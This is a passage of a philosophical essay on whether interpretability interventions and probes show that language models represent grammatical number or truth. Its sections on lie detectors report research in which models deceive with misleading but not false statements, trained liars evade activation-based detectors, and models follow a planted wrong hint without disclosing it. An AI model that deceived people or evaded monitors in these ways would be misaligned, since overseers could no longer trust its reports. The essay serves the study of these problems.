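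The experiment is weakest on misrepresentation. After a swap the model writes "are" after a singular subject, but the researchers caused that error, just as someone can hold a thermostat's relay in the wrong position. Without intervention the model made no errors, so the researchers had none to correct. They could try harder prompts, such as "The key to the cabinets that the men painted". Suppose the model wrongly prefers "are" on 50 of 400 such prompts, the direction has its usual plural value on 40 of those, and resetting it to its singular value restores "is" on 36. Misrepresentation would then explain those 36 errors well. If the direction had its singular value on all 50, something else would have to be causing the errors.

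Harding also points out that interchange interventions presuppose some of what they are supposed to show. We can say that a swap makes the state represent a plural subject only if the state correctly represented the source input's subject. That assumption is reasonable when the model gets the source input right, as it did here. It is riskier for inputs on which the model behaves strangely, which are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

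The three criteria together are not very demanding, since a thermostat meets them. Its metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and the thermostat uses the strip to control the heating. The strip can also be wrong. If a lamp warms it in a cold room, the heating stays off until the strip is cooled. Anyone who thinks that a thermostat represents nothing will want a further condition, and theories of representation differ on what it should be.

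### Information and functional role

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Fred Dretske's strict version, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Other versions require only that the state make *p* more probable. On either version, a state can control a network's output without carrying the relevant information. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a direction in Pythia-70M that could switch the verb to the plural, but on their test sentences its value ordinarily followed the wrong noun.

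Carrying information isn't enough either, since the relay's position also carries information about the temperature. And if a state must guarantee *p* to carry the information that *p*, it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong, because it would never occur without *p*. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning, and can be wrong later.

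According to functional-role theories, the content of a state depends on its role in the system, meaning what brings it about, what it leads to, and how it combines with other states. An interchange intervention tests for this role more directly than for what the other theories require, but it covers only part of the role. For example, a plural subject in English calls for "have" and "they" as well as "are", so an intervention that tests only "are" leaves the other effects untested. Harding notes that these theories need an addition if the content is about things outside the model. Either the role has to extend into the world, or something else, such as a causal connection, has to fix what the state refers to. The addition matters less for grammatical number, which is a property of the text.

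### Selected functions and gradient descent

Teleosemantic theories also require a state to have a history that gives it a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals to survive, and a heart that stops still has that function. Similarly, frogs snap at small dark flying things because those things were usually food. A frog that snaps at something inedible makes a mistake, even if everything inside it is working as usual. Function also distinguishes the thermostat's strip from its relay, if design counts as a kind of selection. The designers included the strip to track the temperature and the relay to switch a current.

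On a theory of this kind, interventions alone cannot establish premise 4. If a network with the same weights arose by chance, it would respond identically to every swap, but its states would represent nothing because they would have no selected functions.

Trained networks do have a history. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures the network's error on examples and repeatedly changes the weights to lower it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is similar enough to natural selection, since weights that reduce error persist much as traits that increase fitness do. They think it is irrelevant that mutations are random and the changes in gradient descent are not, because both processes create a standard for normal and abnormal working. That seems right, because a trait gets its function from the reason it persisted, however it first arose.

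Even if training gives the whole network a function, some states inside it may not have one. The noise a heart makes, for example, is only a by-product of pumping blood. To show that a direction has the function of carrying number, researchers would need evidence that carrying number helped to lower the error during training. They could look for this in copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If verb agreement improved as the direction began to carry number, and ablating the direction in those copies removed the improvement, that would be fairly good evidence. A dormant direction has no effect on ordinary outputs, so it is hard to see how training could have selected it for carrying anything.

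Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the function also depends on the kind of training. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text. Many models then go through a second stage, in which human ratings of their answers guide further training, and raters may prefer answers that are true and helpful. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would still be the most probable completion of "The capital of Poland is". That answer would be a success for a model with only pre-training, but a mistake for one whose raters had rewarded truth. The kind of training hardly matters for choosing between "is" and "are", since both kinds normally favour the correct verb.

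### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places. Structural-correspondence theories extend this idea to internal states. Neuroscientists have found such a correspondence in the hippocampus of rats, where cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together.

Correspondences are easy to find, however. Someone could probably match slight differences in colour between a person's neurons to relations between objects in the room, but nobody would call this a representation. Williams therefore adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, which rules out the colours of neurons. Second, success must depend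 on how well those relations match the relations outside the system. Distances in a frog's brain activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

The thermostat fails the first part. The strip bends more as the room gets colder, so the order of its shapes matches the order of temperatures. But the boiler responds only to whether the contact is open or closed, so differences in bend that don't open or close the contact have no effect on it.

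Williams finds some evidence for the first part in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied models that answered questions about capital cities after seeing an example about France and Paris. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the activation. Before this step the answer would have been "Poland", and after it the answer was "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often had the matching effect, turning "China" into "Beijing", though 37 per cent of these interventions did nothing. Williams tentatively suggests that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" and takes the same step from "Poland". If so, the model is sensitive to a relation between activations, whereas an ordinary swap shows only that one activation matters.

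For the second part, Williams turns to an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. Moving an activation away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving it closer helped slightly. Williams thinks the experimenters should have measured success by how probable the answers were, not by whether they were true, because these models had only pre-training. He also objects that they didn't test a rival correspondence, between the activations and the way people use place names in text. Researchers could compare the two correspondences by improving each one separately and seeing which change helps the model more.

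None of this helps much with grammatical number, because it has only two values, and any two different states correspond to "singular" and "plural" in one order or the other. Dates would be a better case, because researchers have found directions in language models along which events lie in chronological order. If moving an activation in equal steps along such a direction made the model's answers advance by similar numbers of years, that would be evidence that the model exploits the order.

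### Two arguments that language models have representations

Goldstein and Levinstein take a further condition from Jerry Fodor, who held that genuine representations must have causal powers. This rules out states that a probe can detect but the network never uses. In their example, a model given "I ate these" assigns "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the state that supposedly marks number from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, they have causal evidence that the model uses that state. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from experiments of this kind that language models' representations have causal effects.

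This is a good answer to the worry that the state is idle, but not to the worries behind premises 2 and 3. The edit could succeed through a dormant direction, or because the state only distinguishes "these" from "this". They also argue that language models meet four conditions besides having causal powers: information, selection, matching structure, and reasoning that follows familiar human patterns. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some degree, but think that language models do much better. However, their evidence for different conditions often comes from different models. Such evidence can support the claim that language models have representations on one theory or another, but a claim about a particular state needs evidence about that state.

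For Yetman, a single state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in conditions don't disrupt it. Yetman prefers robustness to Shea's criterion of success because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but is still using a map.

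The rival explanation that Yetman takes most seriously is that the model uses a look-up table, with a stored answer for each input. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 sixty examples that matched numerical colour codes to names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they had matched codes and names at random. They then shifted the codes so that each pair was new but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent, which stored pairs can't easily explain.

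Yetman accepts that such behaviour isn't proof. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar street may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in that town. The rule guides her without carrying information about the streets. Yetman therefore relies on probes and interventions for the rest of the argument. Yetman is less convincing in treating representation as the only serious alternative to a look-up table, since a rule like the driver's is neither.

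### Evidence from behaviour, and tacit representation

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence needs support from behaviour. They illustrate this with the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. During a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it, and either attitude might lead her to say the same things. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when the circumstances change, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference, and recommend combining internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour across many settings.

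Their argument is about beliefs, desires and intentions, and a direction can represent grammatical number without being any of these. But a weaker version still applies. If the swap changed "is" to "are" but left "has" and "it" unchanged, the researchers would have found something that controls one choice of verb, and it would be premature to say that it represents the subject's number. They could learn whether the effect is this narrow only by looking at more of the model's behaviour.

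Sometimes a system's behaviour justifies a description that matches no separate state inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's moves, but nothing in the program stood for that rule. This could happen if a program gave itself a point for every square its pieces could move to. After both players have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting position and 13 from h5. The program would therefore tend to bring its queen out, even though its designer never wrote a rule about queens.

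A representation is explicit if a distinct state carries the content and other processes respond to that state. It is tacit if the system behaves as though it had the content because of how the whole system works. Interventions of the kind in premise 1 test for explicit representations, so a failed search doesn't show that the description was wrong. A successful intervention can also mislead. Reducing the points for each square would keep the queen at home longer, but the points are the same in every position, so they carry no information about the game. They also affect the bishops and rooks. The points fail Harding's first criterion, even though they control the behaviour.

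A language model could handle agreement tacitly too, through thousands of separate associations between nouns and verbs. If changing activations along one direction switches the verb between singular and plural for many different nouns, that is evidence for an explicit marker of number. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects may still be tacit, existing only in how the weights respond to the marker. Swapping activations between prompts can't show whether the model also represents the rule, since the same rule applies to every prompt.

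## Contents that a narrow set of tests cannot tell apart

According to premise 5, the direction in the "key" experiment represents that the subject is plural, and not something that merely coincides with this in the prompts. Take the prompts in which "key" or "keys" is the only noun, such as "The keys over there". The direction might mean that the subject is plural, that the nearest noun before the verb is plural, that the subject ends in -s, or that the next word should be "are". All four contents predict that inserting the plural value will change "is" to "are". (Prompts that end in "to the cabinet" already count against the second, since the nearest noun there is singular in both versions.)

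Three more tests distinguish these contents. In two, researchers only read the direction's value during an ordinary run. In the third, they insert the plural value at the word "key" in a sentence whose verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects, then check the next pronoun.

| Test | Subject is plural | Nearest noun is plural | Subject ends in -s | Write "are" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
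| Insert the plural value into "The key over there" | "are" | "are" | "are" | "are" |
| Read the value on "The key to the cabinets" | singular | plural | singular | singular |
| Read the value on "The children" | plural | plural | singular | plural |
| Insert the plural value into "The key fell and Anna picked" | "them" | "them" | "them" | "it" |

Only the first content fits all the new results if they are singular, plural and "them". The second row assumes that the model then writes "is". If it wrongly prefers "are", a plural value would fit both "nearest noun" and "write 'are'". In the last row, "them" would be more informative than "it", because the model might keep a separate record of number for pronouns, in which case "it" would fit any of the four contents.

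A result helps to choose between two contents, C₁ and C₂, only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does:

new odds of C₁ over C₂ = old odds × P(result | C₁) / P(result | C₂)

If a "key" swap has a 96 per cent chance of success under both contents, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more successes would leave the odds unchanged. Suppose researchers instead insert the value from "The children" into "The key over there", and success has a probability of 96 per cent under the plural-subject content and 4 per cent under the -s content. One success then multiplies the odds in favour of the plural-subject content by 24.

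No list of tests can rule out every alternative interpretation of a direction. For example, a direction that seems to represent a plural subject could instead represent that the subject is plural and the sentence has fewer than forty words. Researchers can reasonably ignore an interpretation like this until someone gives a reason why a network would track that combination. But they do have to consider whether the direction represents the ending -s, because most English plurals have it.

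### Flies and small dark things

The network would behave differently depending on which of the contents in the table it represented, so experiments can choose between them. Philosophers have worried more about contents that would remain in dispute even if we knew the whole mechanism. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. The cells involved could represent flies, food, or small dark moving things, since a fly is all three. People can agree that the frog would snap at a dark pellet on a string and still disagree about whether that would be a mistake. Stimulating the cells doesn't settle the question, because the frog would snap whichever content they had.

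Informational theories don't clearly settle which content the state has, since the state makes all three more probable. A strict version favours "small dark moving thing", because the state might guarantee that much but doesn't guarantee food. On that reading, the frog represents the pellet correctly. On a functional-role theory, the content depends on what else the frog does with the state. If the frog stopped snapping at pellets after tasting a few, that would be some reason to say that the state concerned food. If it never learned to stop, the theory would have little basis for choosing among the three.

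Theories that appeal to history do better here, since they imply that snapping at the pellet is a mistake. However, the things frogs caught in the past were both flies and food, so history doesn't determine whether the content is "fly" or "nutritious object", and Williams leaves both descriptions open.

Training history also gives some guidance about the "key" direction. Training text contains phrases like "the key to the cabinets is" and "the children are", so tracking the subject's number would have lowered the network's error more than tracking the nearest noun or the letter s. History is less help with the reading "write 'are' next", because pre-training directly rewarded the right next word. To assess that reading, we have to look at how later layers use the state. If the state affects only one output, it could equally well be a description or an instruction, just as the frog's state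 might mean "food there" or "snap". If later layers use it to choose verbs, pronouns and words like "these", it is hard to read it as an instruction to write any particular word.

### Probes for truth

Researchers looking for a state that represents truth, which they hope to use as a lie detector, have the same problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed earlier that year. They ran true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements through the language model LLaMA 30b, and trained probes on the activations to tell the true statements from the false ones. They then tested the probes on a topic left out of the training. When that topic was scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

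Hardly any of these statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on negated facts fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, when guessing would give about 50. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so the probes were responding to something more complicated. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the unnegated versions of the test sentences, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53 to 60 per cent.

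The original probes had therefore probably found some property that coincides with truth in simple sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Adding negated sentences to the training data excludes the first. The others are harder to exclude because researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled. They could use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief, but to separate truth from what experts accept, they would need to know where the experts are wrong.

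Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids labels. It trains a probe p on pairs that consist of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimizes the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The idea is that if a model treats a statement as true, it should treat the statement's negation as false. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a negation and 0 to every sentence with one has a loss of exactly 0, whatever the sentences are about. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost this result. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for unnegated sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. They had adjusted the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, but the adjustment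 didn't work.

A better adjustment might fix that, but it would not single out truth. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore get just as low a loss.

### Four criteria for belief

Since neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, the same two philosophers later proposed four criteria that a belief-like state should meet together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat all four as matters of degree:

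- *Accuracy*: the state should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker makes a similar assumption, starting with whether it is raining and leaving monetary policy for later.
- *Coherence*: the state should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict.
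- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the state should work for every subject matter.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, when it decides what to write.

Suppose a direction separates true from false statements about the locations of cities. Uniformity requires the same direction to work, with the same sign, for statements about the sizes of numbers or the properties of plants. If true statements about cities have high values along the direction and true statements about numbers have low values, researchers need to know the topic before they can interpret a value, and Herrmann and Levinstein count this as a failure of uniformity. If uniformity holds, researchers can apply a direction found with easy questions to questions whose answers they don't know.

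Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience. If a model tracked truth with a different state for each domain, they would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They also expect the standard to change as methods improve. For example, if researchers could predict which layer holds the verdict on a complex sentence, a method that looked in different layers for different sentences could still count as uniform.

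To distinguish truth from its rivals, the new domains have to include cases where truth and its rivals predict different values. Uniformity across many domains is not enough, because "accepted by experts" could also be perfectly uniform across cities, numbers and plants. Similarly, "The children" helps with grammatical number in a way that another regular noun would not.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is also harder to test whether a network uses a representation of truth than whether it uses one of grammatical number, because a change in belief has no fixed effect on what the network says, whereas a change in number switches "are" to "is". For example, true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two will say different things.

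### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has found truth directions that generalize better than the 2023 results suggested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has such a direction, but reports that truth probes generalized well. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria. Large models scored well on accuracy, coherence was moderate, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains, and the results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. A direction found in a single domain that also worked in the others would be stronger evidence of uniformity, because the search would not have selected for consistency across domains.

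Negation still makes probes fail in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The measure of success was the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. From layer 4, this was close to 1 on the affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10 it was close to 0 on the negated statements, so the probes ranked them almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalized well. A plausible explanation is that the early state marks whether the statement would be true without "not", and that the model takes the negation into account later. Tests on affirmative statements alone would have shown near-perfect "truth" directions at both depths. However, Levinstein and Herrmann saw probes fail even in late layers, so the choice of layer can't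 explain every failure.

A model may also have both general and local truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a probe on all its domains together, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated the process, which gave several directions that were accurate in every domain. After removing these general directions, it still found others that worked well in one domain and were little better than guessing elsewhere. So a probe trained on a single domain may pick up a mixture of the two kinds, and its success in that domain doesn't show how much of each it contains.

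A lie detector based on even a perfect truth direction would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false, which a detector of falsehood would not flag. In *Did you lie*, detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. But on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. These detectors may have partly been picking up the instruction to lie, which is present in every prompted lie but in none of the trained ones.

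### New nouns learned from pictures

Grammatical number is easier to study because researchers can invent nouns. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (September 2026), Studdiford and Misra taught two small vision-language models a new noun and its plural. They added an embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word at the model's input) for each form and trained only those embeddings. The embeddings started near the average of those for 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so they initially favoured neither singular nor plural. The models also received each form as a single unit, without its spelling.

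In one condition, the new words came with pictures of one or two imaginary creatures, and the caption wording, "Look at the ...", was the same for singular and plural. In the other, there were no pictures, and words like "its" and "their" in the sentences indicated the number. The researchers then tested verb agreement in text alone, with up to three nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The models chose the right verb more often than chance in every case, though less often than with real nouns. After learning from pictures, the smaller model was right about 74 per cent of the time.

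The researchers had also prepared four kinds of intervention, including DAS with a single direction, before the new words existed, using only sentences with real nouns. They measured how far each intervention shifted the odds from the original verb to the verb of the opposite number, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. The same interventions generally worked on sentences with the new nouns, whether the model had learned those nouns from pictures or text.

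A statistical comparison of three of the methods found no significant difference between the two ways of learning (p = 0.65). This result alone would not show that the two are equivalent, but the estimate is fairly precise. The difference was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.15 (95 per cent interval roughly −0.36 to 0.22). By comparison, the estimated effect of DAS with no intervening nouns was about 4.3. The fourth method was weaker for nouns learned from pictures in some repeat runs.

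These results rule out several contents that the "key" experiment could not. The interventions can't depend on a stored association between particular nouns and verbs, because the new nouns had no such associations when the researchers fitted the interventions. They can't depend on a final -s either. If the state carried the number of the nearest noun, the models would have chosen the wrong verb whenever another noun came between the subject and the verb, and they usually didn't.

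However, the tests do not rule out "write a plural verb next" as the content of the state. The researchers intervened at the last word before the verb and measured only which verb the model preferred. They used 180 pairs of verbs, so the state is not specific to "are", but a state that meant only "use a plural verb" would have passed every test. The smaller model sometimes used the new words correctly after "one" or "three", which suggests it had learned more about them than which verbs they take, but the researchers didn't intervene in those examples.

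The study also doesn't show that the same state carries number when the model is given a picture, because the pictures appeared only while the model was learning the words. Researchers could test this by giving the model a picture of two creatures, inserting the value from a picture of one, and checking whether the noun in the caption changes from plural to singular. The result for learned words may also depend on the models' design, because they use the same embedding to read a word and to write it. The pictures taught the models when to write each form, and the shared embedding could have carried this over to reading. Studdiford and Misra tested only two models from one family, and only in English.

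### The world or the text

Even if the direction represents number in every construction, it might represent a word's grammatical number or the number of things the word refers to. These usually match, but "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair. Suppose the direction has its plural value on "The scissors on the table", and inserting the singular value changes "are" to "is". If the model gives the same answer as before when asked how many tools are on the table, the direction probably represents grammatical number. If that answer changes too, the direction may carry some information about quantity.

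Williams considers a more general form of this problem for models that have received only text. In a 2020 thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one speaker. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand messages about coconuts, however sensible its replies are.

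Williams thinks this argument is most convincing if only causal or informational contact can connect a state to things in the world. The octopus arguably has indirect contact with coconuts, since they affect what people write about them. But people also write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is present. A match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of the world might be a better basis for content about the world. For example, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the activations for colour words in text-only models were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves.

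But text has a structure too. People may use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because the colours are similar. A model that used only these patterns of wording would then also match the similarities between the colours.

We can't tell from a model's training alone which structure it uses. Pre-training rewards only probable text, but facts can help predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first compute a country's real capital and then select a likely mistake. Another model might produce the same mistake directly from patterns in the wording.

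Williams proposed a comparison for place names in which researchers strengthen the match with the world and the match with text separately. It can settle the question only where the facts and the wording differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". France would not help, because Paris is both its capital and, very likely, the city that people mention with it most often.

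## Stating the range over which a representational claim holds

Suppose further tests have ruled out the rival contents, and everyone agrees that the "key" direction represents a plural subject in the prompts the researchers used. The researchers could still be wrong to claim that it does so in every English sentence. Premise 6 is that the evidence supports the claim over the whole range for which researchers assert it, and nobody can check this until they state the range.

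### The parts of a domain

The domain of a representational claim has five parts:

- the model, at a particular stage of training;
- the inputs, including how common each kind is;
- the interventions;
- the measured outputs;
- the rate of error that the researchers will tolerate.

A claim about a fully trained model may be false of an earlier checkpoint. The largest Pythia model in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, for instance, couldn't do the name task until about training step 3,000. The mix of inputs also matters, because interchange intervention accuracy is an average. If a swap works on short prompts and fails on long ones, researchers can get almost any score by changing the proportion of short prompts.

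The choice of interventions can matter just as much. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with smaller networks meant to imitate it. Each trial ran both networks on one image, replaced some of their hidden units' values with values from another image, and checked whether they still gave the same digit. One smaller network, which kept the 256 most variable of the 512 units in a layer, agreed with the original in 99 per cent of trials when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, but in only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Agreement also depended on which output was measured. In another test with a 50 per cent chance of replacement, it was 0.67 when the score counted matching digits and 0.58 when the score compared the networks' probabilities.

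With all five parts filled in, the claim about control in the invented experiment might read as follows. The prompts given to the fully trained model begin "The key" or "The keys" and continue with a phrase from a fixed list, and every prompt is equally likely. At the last word before the verb, the value along the direction is replaced with its value from a prompt whose subject has the opposite number. In at least 90 per cent of cases, this will switch the model's preference between "is" and "are".

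If researchers add that the direction represents a plural subject, and their evidence comes from these trials, the addition has the same limits.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even inside the domain, a sample only gives an estimate. Suppose a swap succeeds in 60 out of 60 trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

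f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so a perfect score still allows a failure rate of about 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the researchers would need 299 successes in a row. The 96 successes out of 100 in the invented experiment allow a failure rate of up to about 8.9 per cent, which only just supports the claim of 90 per cent success.

These limits assume that the trials are independent, that the researchers fixed the number of trials in advance, and that they tested only one direction. If they tested 20 directions and picked one with a perfect score, a simple correction for the number of directions tested would raise the limit for 60 successes from 4.9 to about 9.5 per cent.

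Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the score looks good enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* accounts for this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. Simple confidence sequences require many trials. One needed 1,141 to establish that the smaller digit network agreed with the original at least 90 per cent of the time under mild swaps, whereas a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 64.

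An average can also hide a consistent failure. Suppose one prompt in twenty has a plural noun just before the verb, and the swap fails on every such prompt. A random sample of 60 prompts has a 4.6 per cent chance of including none of them. Researchers can look for rare failures by testing the prompts they suspect will fail more often, then giving those results less weight in the average. If they test a kind of prompt at four times its normal rate, for example, each result should count a quarter as much. In the digit experiments, this method was better at finding failures than at confirming a high score.

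All these calculations apply to the distribution that the researchers sampled. Sixty successes with "key" put no limit on the failure rate with "dog".

### Pearl's levels and the quantity estimated

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question, before they choose a method. They sort these questions into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level, association, concerns whether an activation and a behaviour vary together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing the activation changes the behaviour. The third, counterfactual, concerns whether a different activation would have led to different behaviour on one particular occasion. Evidence for an answer at one level does not by itself support an answer at a higher level.

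Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it computes the decision. If replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but they cannot yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist with new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). If they find a change that would have made the model refuse one successful jailbreak, the finding applies only to that prompt until they know more about how the model works.

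Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing only whether a swap is made, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. The difficulty is deciding what should stay fixed. For example, the answer to "Would the model have written 'are' without this attention head?" may depend on whether later layers are allowed to compensate for the missing head.

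One study examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often their wording goes beyond the evidence. Roughly half could be read as claiming something at a higher level than the method supported. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the study counted as a counterfactual claim, so it is better evidence of loose vocabulary than of mistaken conclusions. But one common pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of inputs, the error premise 6 is meant to exclude.

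Their account also explains why more data from the same domain can't correct this error. The plural-subject and look-up hypotheses remain in the same equivalence class after the "key" swaps, meaning that the available tests cannot distinguish them. The experiment can estimate the success rate on "key" prompts, where the two hypotheses make the same prediction, but not the rate for "The dogs near the door", where their predictions differ.

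### Carrying a result to new inputs

Transportability is the question of when a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. It has a simple answer if the settings differ only in how common each kind of input is. Let k be a kind of input, P(success | k) the success rate for that kind in the original experiment, and P*(k) its share of the new inputs. Then

new success rate = Σ P(success | k) × P*(k)

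Suppose that 10 of the original 100 prompts had a plural noun just before the verb, and that all four failures were among them. The swap then succeeded on 6 of those 10 prompts and on all 90 others. If half the prompts in a new collection have such a noun, the predicted success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. This prediction is rough because ten prompts are too few for a good estimate, but a new experiment can check it. If the new collection also contains other nouns, such as "dog", the formula doesn't cover them because their success rates haven't been measured. To extend the prediction to "dog", the researchers need a reason to think that it works like "key".

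In real models, some intervention effects carry over to new inputs and others don't, and success on the original prompts is a poor guide to which will. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction didn't change behaviour reliably. They also cite steering vectors that were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's weights that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt. As an example of transfer across distributions, they cite "function vectors" (Todd and colleagues, 2023). Studdiford and Misra fitted their interventions on real nouns and found that they also worked on nouns the models had only just learned.

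Failed steering is weaker evidence against a representation than a failed interchange intervention, however, because steering adds the same amount to every activation. Suppose later layers choose "are" whenever the value along a direction is above 0. In short prompts, singular subjects give a value of −2, so adding 3 raises it to 1 and the verb changes to "are". In long news sentences, singular subjects give −5, so adding 3 raises it only to −2. Steering fails on the news sentences even though the direction plays the same role in both. An interchange intervention would still work there because it would insert the value that a plural subject has in news sentences.

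Joshi and colleagues want three kinds of evidence before anyone infers "the model represents politeness" from "this vector controls politeness". The vector should work on other distributions, affect little besides politeness, and combine predictably with other interventions. The last requirement is demanding, and they note that changes to a model sometimes add up and sometimes interfere with each other.

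### Controls for a particular variable, and null results

A swap might also succeed over a wide range of inputs for reasons that have little to do with the variable in the claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes to measure this with a control that keeps the procedure but removes the variable's identity:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

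The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was wrong. The added sentence raised the rate at which three models answered X by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models seldom mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the choice attributed to the expert.

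Some interventions seemed to show that it did. Inserting activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the model's output by 0.194. But inserting activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert named. In another test, a direction predicted the named option very well and had a larger effect than a random direction of a similar kind. But the random direction alone was too easy a control, because a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way with the options' labels scrambled reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

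None of the three main models passed the full test. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. The design also couldn't separate which option the expert named from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations make no use of the expert's choice. A failed test shows only that the claim is not established and, like a successful one, it covers only the intervention, place in the network, strength and output that were tested. The information could have taken a route that the experiment didn't touch. If the "key" researchers swap the direction in layer 6 and see no effect on sentences with relative clauses, the model could still have a marker of number for such sentences in layer 9.

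### Trimming the domain until nothing can fail

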